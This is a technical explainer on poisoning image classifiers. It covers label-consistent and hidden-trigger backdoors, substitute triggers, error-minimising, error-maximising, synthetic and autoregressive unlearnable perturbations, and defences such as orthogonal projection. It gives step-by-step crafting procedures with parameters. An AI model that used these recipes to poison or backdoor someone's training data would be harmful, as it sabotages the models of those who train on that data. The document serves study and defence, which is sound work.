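Wrong labels make the poisoned images easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set by loss. Of the 50,000 images in the set, 100 were poisoned. About 20 of those were among the 300 images with the highest loss, and a person looking at them could immediately see that their labels were wrong.

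Putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues put it on 1,250 images, a quarter of the class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes, so repetition alone is not enough. In the one-step calculation, these images push the weights towards the trigger as hard as mislabelled ones would. In later steps, the model learns to recognise a correctly labelled dog by its looks, so p approaches 1 and the push fades. A dog labelled "parrot" keeps a low p, and so keeps pushing the weights, until the model has learned the trigger.

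Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One version used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other, which worked better, adjusted the pixels to raise the loss of a separately trained classifier, within a limit on the total change. This limit equals a root-mean-square change of about 5.4 steps out of 255 per value, close to the 6/255 that Yu and colleagues allow for availability perturbations. Each poisoned image thus carries two perturbations, one computed for that image to obscure its content and the trigger that all the poisoned images share.

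With the pixel-adjusting version and a fully visible trigger, 75 correctly labelled images gave a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also found that, throughout training, the model's loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger and high when they removed it, so the model was relying on the trigger to classify them.

They then made the trigger fainter. The usual version replaces a corner of the picture with a 3×3-pixel black-and-white pattern. The faint version adds a fixed amount, the amplitude, to the pixel values where the pattern is white and subtracts it where the pattern is black. They tried amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255 on the dog class. The fainter triggers failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300, which is 6% of the class and 0.6% of the whole training set. At 300 images, success rose as the amplitude went from 16 to 64 and then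 levelled off. Using a full-strength trigger at test time helped here too, and it succeeded almost always wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time.

Data augmentation, a common training practice, can break the repetition. It randomly flips and crops the training images so that the model sees more variety. A flip moves a corner pattern to the opposite corner and mirrors it, and a crop can cut part of it off. Augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially useless. Turner and colleagues then put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip leaves the set of patterns unchanged. Augmentation raised the success rate of this four-corner trigger. They conjecture that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, which pushes the model towards the trigger. With the four-corner pattern at amplitude 16, the attack again worked with about 300 images.

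Only one of these attacks visibly lowered accuracy on clean images. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the model failed on that entire class whenever the trigger was missing. Huang and colleagues got the same result by perturbing every bird in CIFAR-10. A pattern that works as a backdoor when added to part of a class also works as an availability attack on that class when added to all of it.

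The method may be less dependable outside CIFAR-10. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, had difficulty reproducing it on ImageNet with the published steps. They succeeded after starting from a network already trained to resist adversarial examples, but a poisoner cannot count on the trainer to start from such a network.

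### Keeping the trigger out of the training images

All of these attacks put the trigger in the poisoned images, however faintly, so a careful trainer could find it. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) introduces an attack in which the trainer never receives an image with the trigger on it. The attack targets trainers who start from a pretrained network and retrain only its last layer or layers. The earlier layers turn each image x into a list of features f(x), and the poisoner can compute them too if the network is public.

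Suppose the poisoner wants dogs with a sticker to come out as parrots. They take a parrot photograph a and a dog photograph with the sticker on it, s̃, and look for an image z that solves

$$\min_{z}\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-a\|_\infty\le \tfrac{16}{255}$$

A person sees z as a parrot, which matches its label, but the last layer receives almost the same input from z as from a dog with a sticker. Saha and colleagues compute many such images together, drawing new dog photographs and sticker positions at each step, so that the attack works on dogs the poisoner has never seen.

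If the trainer retrains only the last layer, that layer is a logistic regression on the features f(x), so the calculation above applies with f(x) in place of x. The poisoned images have different perturbations in their pixels, where a person would look for repetition, but they share a component in their features, and the weights respond to that component.

Saha and colleagues tested this on pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. The trigger was a patch covering less than 2% of the picture. Accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. Accuracy on images from the other class with the patch was 43.7%, down from 98.7% for an unpoisoned network, so the poisoned network misclassified more than half of them. Hiding the trigger barely weakened the attack in this test, since pasting the patch openly and changing the labels, as Gu and colleagues did, lowered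 accuracy to 42.4% with the same number of poisoned images.

The attack was less effective in harder settings. When the trainer retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on patched images recovered from 50.4% to 64.6%, presumably because the features had moved away from those the poisoner had matched. With 20 classes, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time when it had to fool the network about one class, but only 30.7% when it had to work on all the others. Goldblum and colleagues report that targeted poisoning attacks that match features in the same way are brittle when the poisoner doesn't know the trainer's architecture and settings.

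### Other people can use the backdoor

In Chen and colleagues' tests, the trigger acted like a password, since none of the wrong patterns they tried activated the backdoor. But they chose those patterns without looking at the model. Sun and colleagues asked what someone could do with the finished model and some test images, but without the trigger or the training data.

One method for making a new trigger from a poisoned classifier starts by making the classifier less sensitive to small changes. It adds random noise to each input, passes the result through a denoising network, and takes the class that the classifier gives most often over many repetitions. It then alters test images, allowing large changes, until this steadier classifier gets them wrong. With an ordinary classifier the changes look like noise, but here dense patches of colour appear, often in colours from the original trigger.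 A person picks a suspicious patch and either crops it or makes a plain square of its main colour to use as the new trigger.

Sun and colleagues tried this on ImageNet classifiers they had poisoned with three of the attacks described above. The figures are attack success rates.

| Attack | Number of classes | Original trigger | Substitute trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped patch (Gu and colleagues) | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% |
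| Stamped patch (Gu and colleagues) | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% |
| Hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues) | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% |
| Hidden trigger (Saha and colleagues) | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% |
| Label-consistent (Turner and colleagues) | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% |
| Label-consistent (Turner and colleagues) | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% |

The substitutes beat the original in every row. The comparison slightly favors them, because in at least one case Sun and colleagues made several substitutes and the table lists the best, while the original is a single fixed pattern. It matters more that substitutes exist at all and that one made from a handful of images works on other images too. Patches cropped at random succeeded only 8% to 20% of the time. The procedure used to make the substitutes did little damage to clean classifiers, so the weakness comes from the poisoning.

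The substitutes didn't have to resemble the original trigger. One original was black and white, chosen because its colours also occur in pandas. Its best substitute was a noisy patch that looked nothing like it and succeeded 88.60% of the time, compared with 75.80% for the original. Substitutes also worked when the trigger was kept out of the training images, as the rows for the hidden trigger show.

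Sun and colleagues picked the patches themselves and acknowledge that their experience may have helped, so they gave the method to five people who had studied computer science but didn't know about backdoor attacks. These participants distinguished poisoned classifiers from clean ones 89% of the time, and the triggers they built worked on 97% of images. The test was small, and its classifiers came from the easiest round of a public benchmark.

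This weakness comes from using one pattern everywhere. The poisoner needs the model to respond to the trigger on any image, so anyone who finds a pattern that sets off the same response can also use it on any image. They can find one without a leaked photograph or any of the training data. A trainer can search the finished model in the same way, and other defences can look for the pattern that the poisoned images share. Sun and colleagues worked only with patches, though, and say that their method doesn't carry over directly to triggers that are blended into the image or warp it.

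## How do per-sample perturbations stop a model from learning?

An availability poisoner has no trigger to present later, so the perturbations don't have to repeat across images. But the one-step calculation for logistic regression suggests that if every image carries its own unrelated pattern, the model barely responds to any of them. For example, in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) added different random noise to each CIFAR-10 image, within the 8/255 bound, and a ResNet-18 trained on these images still reached 90.52% accuracy on clean test images. The per-sample perturbations of Huang and colleagues are no larger, but they reduce accuracy to 19.93% because of how the poisoner computes them.

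### The exact problem is too expensive

Ideally, the poisoner would choose perturbations so that a model trained on the perturbed images has the highest possible loss on clean ones. Write L for that clean loss. The perturbation δᵢ doesn't appear in L directly and affects it only through the trained parameters θ*, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_i}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta^{*}}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta^{*}}{\partial \delta_i}$$

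The factor ∂L/∂θ* is an ordinary gradient, and ∂θ*/∂δᵢ is the rate at which the final parameters would change if one training image had been slightly different from the start. To compute the second factor, the poisoner has to differentiate back through every update of the training run. In *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) train for 100 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, or about 39,000 updates. The poisoner would have to differentiate through all of them to take a single step on the perturbations, then run the full training again before the next step.

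Fowl and colleagues call the problem intractable for this reason. Many attacks on very simple classifiers solve the training problem exactly. For deep networks, replacing the full training run with a few steps doesn't work well. An approximation that adjusts the perturbations until their training gradients point in a harmful direction left accuracy at 53.67%. The methods that succeeded solved an easier problem instead.

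### Error-minimising noise

Huang and colleagues drop the clean loss altogether and make the perturbed images as easy as possible to fit:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The parameters θ here belong to the poisoner's surrogate model. Both minimisations lower the same loss, so the poisoner can alternate between them. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

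1. Start with an untrained ResNet-18 as the surrogate.
2. Train it on ten batches of images with their current perturbations.
3. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through all the images, adjusting each perturbation with 20 gradient steps that lower the loss.
4. Measure the surrogate's error on the perturbed images. Stop if it is below 1%, and otherwise return to step 2.

Each of the 20 gradient steps has the form

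$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\big)\Big),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The sign function keeps the gradient's direction but not its size, so every pixel value moves by exactly α, or 0.8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Clipping keeps every value within 8 of the original.

If one red value in the photograph of a dog is 120 and its gradient is negative, raising the value would lower the loss, so the attack raises it.

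| Step | Sign of the gradient | Red value after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | negative | 120.8 |
| 2 | negative | 121.6 |
| 3 | positive | 120.8 |
| 4 to 12 | negative each time | rises by 0.8 a step to 128.0 |
| 13 | negative | 128.8, clipped to 128.0 |

The value then stays at 128 unless the gradient changes sign. The other 3,071 values change at the same time, each in its own direction, and the next round starts from the resulting values.

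The surrogate trains on only ten batches per round, and Huang and colleagues stress that it should train far less than a normal model. This is probably because a well-trained surrogate would already recognise the dog, leaving little loss for the perturbation to remove. A surrogate that can barely recognise dogs can reach a low loss only if the perturbation itself indicates the label. The whole procedure takes about 60% as long as training a model normally. Yu and colleagues timed it at roughly an hour for CIFAR-10 on one GPU.

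Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to small training gradients. A sample whose loss is close to zero barely changes the parameters, so the model has "nothing" to learn from it. This describes the surrogate at the end of the procedure, but not the trainer's network at the start of its own training. That network starts from different random parameters and has a high loss on the perturbed images, so it has to learn something to reduce the loss.

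### Error-maximising noise

If the poisoner changes the minus sign in the update to a plus, each step raises the loss, and the result is an adversarial example. In this case, the surrogate is a network that the poisoner has already trained on clean images, and it stays fixed while the poisoner computes the noise.

Huang and colleagues tried this with 20 steps per image and found that the trainer's network still learned well. Later the same year, Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps within the same bound and reduced accuracy to 6.25%, well below the 19.93% for error-minimising noise and below random guessing.

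The number of steps matters, but the attack can work with fewer than 250. In Fowl and colleagues' tests, 100 steps reduced accuracy to 9.87%, and 50 steps reduced it to 16.53%. Even one step reduced it to 76.35%, so the step count probably doesn't explain all of Huang and colleagues' failure. Luck may also have contributed, since Fowl and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of noise is unstable, that some runs produce much weaker perturbations than others, and that they report one of their better runs.

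The experiments also show that the network does learn from the perturbed training images. It classified 99.99% of them correctly, but only 6.16% of their clean originals.

To see what a network learns from poisoned images, Fowl and colleagues used a targeted version of the noise, which pushes every image of one class towards the same wrong class. Suppose the poisoner pushes all the dogs towards "cat". The images still look like dogs to a person and are still labelled "dog", but the perturbation adds faint features that networks use to recognise cats. A network trained on these images learns to associate those features with "dog", so it classifies clean cats as dogs. In the experiments, the trained networks confused exactly the classes that the poisoner had paired. These consistent errors explain how accuracy can fall below random guessing.

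Fowl and colleagues then kept the perturbed images but replaced each label with the class the surrogate predicted for the image. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 78.98%. They also relabelled the targeted images and left out every image of a cat. The network could still recognise clean cats, even though the training images labelled "cat" all showed other animals and objects with cat features added. A trainer can't use this as a defence, because relabelling requires the poisoner's surrogate or the clean data needed to train one.

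On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, untargeted noise left accuracy at 36.63%, while targeted noise reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that untargeted noise pushes many different classes towards the same few wrong ones, so the added features do little to help predict the label and the network ignores them.

### One perturbation per class or one per image

Error-minimising noise also has a class-wise form. The poisoner keeps one δ for each class and updates it by one step for each image in that class. Huang and colleagues needed only a fifth of the training images to compute these patterns, which they then added to every training image. The figures below are their percentage accuracies for ResNet-18 on clean test images. SVHN is a dataset of house-number digits, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

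| Dataset | Number of classes | Trained on clean images | Per-sample noise | Class-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 96.0 | 8.22 | 9.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.8–95.0 | 19.93 | 16.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 70.5–71.0 | 14.81 | 3.95 |
| ImageNet, first 100 classes | 100 | 60.4 (per-sample test), 76.5 (class-wise test) | 12.20 | 2.70 |

Class-wise noise does more damage than per-sample noise on every dataset except SVHN, where the two differ by less than a point. The gap is widest with 100 classes. The ImageNet row is a loose comparison because Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the images for the per-sample test, to save time, and allowed changes of up to 16/255 on ImageNet.

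A class-wise perturbation can stop a model from learning even if it is random. In 2023, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, added one random pattern per class to CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 10.03%. Random noise that differed from image to image left accuracy at 90.52%. The one-step calculation predicts this contrast. However, Huang and colleagues found that a trainer can still get a useful model from data with random class-wise noise by stopping at around the fifteenth pass through the data, before the network comes to rely on the noise. Error-minimising noise kept accuracy low throughout training.

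Because a class-wise pattern repeats across images, it can also serve as a backdoor trigger. Huang and colleagues added one class's pattern to clean test images of other classes and measured how often the model predicted that class. With error-maximising noise on 20% of the training images, it did so more than 75% of the time. Error-minimising and random patterns reached a similar rate only when at least 80% of the training images carried them. Huang and colleagues suggest that error-maximising noise makes images hard to classify, so those images influence training more and the model learns more of the pattern. Turner and colleagues relied on the same effect when they made images harder to recognise before adding a trigger.

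### What perturbations that all differ have in common

Huang and colleagues thought that class-wise and per-sample noise must work differently. With class-wise noise, the model can learn an explicit link between pattern and label. With per-sample noise, they wrote, "there is no explicit correlation between the noise and the label", so they argued instead that the model ignores samples with a low loss.

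Yu and colleagues tested whether such a link exists by training a linear model to predict each image's label from its perturbation alone. A linear model computes one weighted sum of the pixel values for each class and picks the class with the largest sum. The figures below are the percentages of perturbations the model fitted correctly. DeepConfuse and NTGA are two methods that approximate the original two-level problem.

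| What the linear model had to fit | Training accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0 |
| Error-maximising noise, untargeted | 91.5 |
| Error-maximising noise, targeted | 100.0 |
| DeepConfuse | 100.0 |
| NTGA | 100.0 |

So even the simplest kind of model can almost always predict the label from per-sample perturbations. Yu and colleagues also rebuilt the surrogates with a different activation function, the non-linear step between a network's layers, to check whether the usual one had caused the pattern, and the results hardly changed.

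These results imply that the labels correspond to some real structure in the noise. A linear model can fit even random labels if the data have enough dimensions, but CIFAR-10 perturbations have too few. By Cover's theorem (1965), a flat boundary can usually separate points with random two-class labels only if there are fewer than about two points per dimension. The perturbations have 3,072 dimensions, so the limit is about 6,144 points, and the training set has 50,000. The theorem concerns two classes, but a ten-class linear model that makes no errors must separate every pair of classes, and each pair has 10,000 perturbations, which is still above the limit.

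The update rule suggests where the structure comes from. Suppose that the surrogate is itself linear, with weights wₖ for class k, and gives class k the probability pₖ. The direction that lowers the loss fastest for an image with label y is then

$$-\nabla_x\,\ell=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k\,(w_y-w_k)$$

The image affects this formula only through the probabilities. A barely trained surrogate gives similar probabilities for every image, so it perturbs all images of dogs in nearly the same direction, towards the weights for "dog" and away from the weights for the other classes. A deep surrogate's gradient depends more on the image, so its perturbations differ visibly from one dog image to the next, but they still come from the same parameters and the same label.

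Untargeted error-maximising noise reverses the direction. A well-trained surrogate pushes each dog image mainly towards the wrong class it most resembles, so one moves towards "cat" and another towards "horse". This would explain why a linear model fits that noise least well. In the targeted version, all dog images move towards the same class, and the fit is perfect again. The argument is only a sketch for deep networks, but it agrees with all three rows for error-minimising and error-maximising noise.

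We can then write each perturbation as δᵢ = v + rᵢ, where v is shared by all images of a class and rᵢ is specific to image i. In the one-step calculation, the response to v grows with every image of the class, while the remainders rᵢ contribute little if they are nearly orthogonal. This kind of per-sample availability attack therefore still contains a pattern that repeats across the class.

### Synthetic perturbations

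If a perturbation only has to make the label easy to learn, the poisoner shouldn't need a surrogate model to craft it. Yu and colleagues tested this by generating perturbations independently of the images. They assigned each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube and sampled random points around it, one for each image in the class. They turned each point into a picture by enlarging every coordinate into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, then cropped the picture to size and scaled down its pixel values until it was faint. Each image gets a different perturbation, but the perturbations for one class come from points near the same corner, so a linear model can easily tell the classes apart.

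With these synthetic perturbations, a ResNet-18 reached only 13.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on the first 100 classes of ImageNet. Generating them took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about an hour for either kind of optimised noise. The accuracies are not quite comparable, because the synthetic perturbations are constrained by a root-mean-square limit instead of the 8/255 bound.

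Yu and colleagues conclude that linear separability is sufficient for an availability attack, but their own experiments suggest that the perturbations must also survive any changes the trainer makes to the images before the network sees them. When they left out the blocks and generated every pixel value separately, with the rest of the method unchanged, networks trained with ordinary random cropping and flipping stayed accurate. A crop shifts the whole pattern by a few pixels, which hardly alters a pattern made of large blocks but scrambles one that changes at every pixel.

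### A shortcut that a linear model can't read

Perturbations also don't need to be linearly separable to stop a model from learning. The counterexample is the autoregressive noise that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues built in 2022, in which a fixed rule computes each new value from its neighbours.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose each number in a sequence is the average of the two before it. Starting from 4 and 0, the next numbers are 2, 1, 1.5. Starting from −2 and 6, they are 2, 4, 3. The sequences look unrelated, but in both, the average of any two neighbours minus the next number is zero. A sequence made with a different rule fails this test. If each number is 1.5 times the last minus half the one before, then 4 and 0 are followed by −2, and the test gives 2 − (−2) = 4.

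For images, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues choose one rule for each colour channel of each class. They fill the first two rows and columns of an empty picture with random numbers and slide a window of three by three pixels across it. At each position, the rule computes the bottom-right value as a weighted sum of the other eight:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}$$

They then cut off the random rows and columns and scale the result down. Every image gets fresh starting numbers, so every perturbation is different, and the poisoner needs neither a surrogate nor any data. A filter with the entries β₈, …, β₁, −1 gives zero wherever the rule with those coefficients produced the noise, even after the noise is scaled up or down. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 consist largely of small sliding filters, so they are well suited to finding such a rule. To confirm that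 the task is easy, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the parameters of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise reached 11.75% accuracy. The same ten sets of rules also limited accuracy to 6.77% on SVHN and 11.65% on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. The perturbations are fainter than Yu and colleagues' synthetic ones, with a root-mean-square change of about 4.6 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. At half that strength, they still limited accuracy to 14.28%.

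In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated Yu and colleagues' test on the autoregressive noise. The linear model fitted only 39.58% of the noise, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Their model fitted clean images slightly better than Yu and colleagues' did, presumably because they trained it for longer, so too little training is unlikely to explain the poor fit to the noise.

The reason is probably symmetry. The starting numbers are as likely to be negative as positive, so each pattern is as likely to appear as its exact negative, and the average shift of every pixel across a class is close to zero. A linear model has one fixed weight per pixel and class, and with an average near zero those weights have no fixed pattern to match. The noise identifies the class only through the relations between neighbouring pixels, which follow a rule shared by all the images in the class. Splitting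 δᵢ into a shared v and a remainder doesn't work for autoregressive noise because v is close to zero.

A weaker version of the shortcut account is still consistent with this. The perturbation must predict the label in a way that the trainer's kind of network learns more easily than the pictures' content. For most methods this relationship is linear, but it doesn't have to be. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable", and suspect that optimisation-based methods produce linear noise because it is an easy solution to find.

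### What the network learns besides the shortcut

In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether the network learns only the perturbation, as the shortcut account might suggest. They trained a ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and saved a copy after every pass through the data. They then retrained only the last layer of each copy on 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned only the shortcut, they would give the new last layer few useful features for classifying clean images. The table gives the best accuracy among the saved copies, in per cent.

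| Perturbation during training | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| No training at all (random parameters) | 35.97 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 34.09 |
| Error-minimising, per-sample | 39.56 |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | 43.31 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73 |
| Random, class-wise | 66.79 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 69.99 |

The strict version of the account holds up fairly well for error-minimising noise. The trained layers are hardly more useful than random ones, and with class-wise noise they are slightly worse. The account fails for error-maximising noise because, as Fowl and colleagues' relabelling experiment shows, the noise consists of real features paired with the wrong labels, and a new last layer can pair them with the right ones. With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, the useful layers come from the first few passes through the data, when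 the network learns something about the images that it later loses as the noise comes to dominate training.

The results also depend on the network. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts the image into patches, on the per-sample error-minimising images. It reached 49.57% accuracy, about 12 points more than an untrained transformer. GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, scored 7 points lower after training on the same images than it did untrained.

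These results matter more for privacy than for accuracy. A trainer with 5,000 clean images has no reason to retrain one layer of a damaged network, because a ResNet-18 trained on those images alone does better than any network in the table. But an owner who wants a model to learn nothing from their photographs can't take its low test accuracy as proof that it learned nothing from them.

### Two explanations from 2026

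*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the linear account. If the perturbations offer a linear shortcut, a linear model trained on the perturbed images should rely on it and do badly on clean ones. Yet such models still classify more than 30% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while deep networks do no better than guessing. One possible answer is that a linear model has to detect the faint noise among much larger differences between the images, whereas a deep network can filter those differences out first. Yu and colleagues didn't face this difficulty because they fitted the noise on its own.

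Zhu and colleagues propose to measure how much a network's features for a clean image reveal about its features for the perturbed version of that image. Their measure is mutual information, which for two quantities a and b is

$$I(a;b)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}\right]$$

This measure is zero when a gives no information about b, and it grows as the two become more closely linked. The paper's estimate is 0.71 for a network trained on clean images and 0.67 for one trained on images with random noise. For networks trained on images perturbed by eight existing availability methods, the estimates are between 0.56 and 0.64.

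Across ten kinds of noise, the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation is this high partly because the ten include random noise, which does almost nothing, and Zhu and colleagues' own method, which they designed to reduce mutual information. Without those two, their figures give a rank correlation of 0.57, which could easily be chance with only eight methods. Autoregressive noise, for example, has the lowest mutual information of the eight, but four of the others reduce accuracy more.

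Low mutual information between clean and perturbed features is also consistent with the shortcut explanation. If a network relies on the perturbation and ignores the picture, its features for a clean image will share little information with its features for the perturbed version. The low mutual information may therefore be more an effect of the shortcut than its cause.

The idea led to a stronger attack. Zhu and colleagues assume that the features of each class roughly follow a normal distribution and derive an upper limit on the mutual information. This limit falls as the features within a class become more alike. Their method adjusts the perturbations to make a surrogate's features similar within each class and different between classes, and it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%. The perturbations still differ from image to image, but they are designed to have a similar effect on the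 features of images in the same class. Saha and colleagues' hidden trigger does something similar for a backdoor.

Zhu and colleagues also report that error-maximising noise is about as hard to separate linearly as clean images. But Yu and colleagues measured its linear separability at 91.5% and 100%, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found 100% for the targeted version. Since those two groups agree, autoregressive noise remains the more convincing counterexample.

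Liu and colleagues' *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* argues for the other explanation, that unlearnable examples work by making a deep network behave more like a linear model. Its perturbations are computed with only a linear classifier as the surrogate. This fits the gradient formula above, in which a linear surrogate pushes all images of a class in nearly the same direction. But a network that behaved like a linear model could not classify images well by their autoregressive noise, so the explanation probably applies only to methods whose noise is linearly separable.

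## Why does crowdsourced data discourage reuse of a perturbation?

One perturbation per class takes less computation than one per image, and it did more damage in most of Huang and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues still prefer a different perturbation for every sample because they expect the data to be crowdsourced. "Crowdsourced" here means that many people supply the data, each controls only their own files, and copies of those files circulate.

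Someone who perturbs a holiday photograph before uploading it still has the original on their phone, and may also have sent it to relatives or posted it on another site years earlier. If the original turns up, they can't switch to a new perturbation, because the trainer already has the uploaded file.

Strangers are unlikely to end up with the same perturbation by chance. They would share one if they all used a tool with built-in patterns, or if a platform perturbed their uploads. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) gives the example of a social-media company that perturbs every photograph its users post so that scrapers such as Clearview AI can't train on them.

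### What one leaked pair reveals

Yu and colleagues' argument depends on the trainer getting a leaked pair, which is an original photograph and its perturbed version. The difference between the two is the perturbation.

Suppose every dog image in CIFAR-10 carries the same δ, which raises one particular red value by 6. In the leaked pair, that value is 120 in the original and 126 in the perturbed version, so the trainer can subtract 6 from the same value in every other dog image. If another perturbed image has 87 there, its original value was 81. The trainer does the same for the other 3,071 values and cleans all 5,000 dog images in the training set. If each image has its own δ, the subtraction restores only the leaked image, whose original the trainer already has.

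The number of contributors matters because any one of them can cause the leak. If each original reaches the trainer with probability p, independently of the others, and n images share a perturbation, the trainer can recover that perturbation with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of n = 5,000 originals leaks independently with probability p = 0.001, the chance that at least one leaks is 99.3%. With a separate perturbation on every image, the trainer would expect to get about five originals and would learn nothing about the other 4,995. A company that perturbs its own dataset can keep the originals on a secure server, which makes p very small. Thousands of strangers can't do that, and one contributor who carelessly leaks an original exposes everyone who shares the perturbation.

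A trainer may not need a leak to obtain a perturbation. If a platform perturbs uploads automatically, the trainer can open an account, upload its own photograph of a dog, download the treated version and subtract the original from it. Per-sample perturbations limit what one pair reveals, though a trainer with many pairs could try to train a network to remove perturbations from other images.

Subtraction isn't always exact, because pixel values can't exceed 255. If the original value is 252 and δ adds 8, the leaked pair shows a difference of only 3. The procedure in *Unlearnable Clusters* clips values this way after limiting the pattern to its bound and adding it to the image. A second leaked pair with a mid-range value in that position would reveal the full 8. If the trainer then subtracted 8 from a clipped 255 in another picture where the original was 252, the result would still be wrong,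 at 247, but an error of five steps at a few very bright pixels matters little.

Compression makes δ harder to recover. If the platform saves the perturbed picture as a JPEG, the difference between the two files is δ plus a compression error that depends on the picture. The trainer can average the differences from k pairs, which shrinks the error in proportion to 1/√k if the errors are unrelated. Resizing or cropping can also shift the pattern, so the trainer would have to line the pictures up first.

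### Estimating a shared perturbation without a leak

A trainer can also estimate a class-wise perturbation without any leaked pair, by comparing averages. If every perturbed dog carries δ, their average is the average dog plus δ. The trainer takes other, clean photographs of dogs, averages those too, and subtracts:

$$\hat\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x'_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\tilde x_j,\qquad \text{typical error}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac1m}$$

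Here n is the number of perturbed images, m is the number of clean images x̃, and σ is the standard deviation of a pixel's value across images of different dogs. The table assumes σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. The usual bound on a perturbation is 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Perturbed images of the class | Clean images of the class | Typical error | Error as a share of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
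| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 0.012 | 37% |
| 127 | 127 | 0.031 | 100% |

A trainer in the first row has little use for the estimate, because 5,000 clean images per class already make up a full CIFAR-10 training set. The second row is more realistic, because a trainer with 500 clean images per class, or 5,000 in all, can still gain from the perturbed ones. A network that Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 clean images alone reached only 82.6% accuracy.

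The leftover error is the same for every image in the class, so it might still act as a faint shortcut. The trainer therefore can't use this calculation to predict how much accuracy they would regain. The calculation also assumes that the two sets of dogs are alike. If the perturbed dogs are on sofas and the clean ones are on grass, the estimate will include the difference in background, and using more images won't remove it.

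However, neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so the errors should form smooth blotches. Many perturbations change sharply from pixel to pixel and would stand out against these blotches. This may be why simply looking at the average image of a class can expose a class-wise perturbation, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out.

### Removal with no clean images at all

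In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues introduced a removal method called orthogonal projection, which needs neither leaked pairs nor clean images. For CIFAR-10, it works like this:

1. Train a logistic regression on the pixels of the perturbed images, for 20 passes through the data. This gives ten lists of 3,072 weights, one per class.
2. Convert the ten lists into ten directions q₁, …, q₁₀ that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
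3. Remove each image's component along every one of these directions.
4. Train an ordinary network on the resulting images.

Step 3 replaces each image x′ with

$$x_r=x'-\sum_{k=1}^{10}(q_k\cdot x')\,q_k$$

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (100, 50), and the perturbation is δ = (3, 4), so the perturbed image is x′ = (103, 54). If the linear model has found the perturbation's direction, q = (0.6, 0.8), then q·x′ = 105, and removing 105q from x′ leaves (40, −30). For the clean image, q·x = 100, and removing 100q also leaves (40, −30). Removing the component along q therefore eliminates the perturbation, but also any real image content in that direction.

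The linear model can find the direction for the same reason a shared trigger works. The pattern contributes to the weights once for each of the 5,000 images that carry it.

The table shows percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images for a ResNet-18.

| Perturbation | Same for the whole class? | Ordinary training | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.37 | 90.16 |
| Random noise | Yes | 10.03 | 90.37 |
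| Error-minimising | Yes | 14.49 | 89.98 |
| One altered pixel | Yes | 15.35 | 87.94 |
| Four blocks of random colour | Yes | 10.32 | 86.87 |
| Synthetic (Yu and colleagues) | No | 25.75 | 87.99 |
| NTGA | No | 40.78 | 82.21 |
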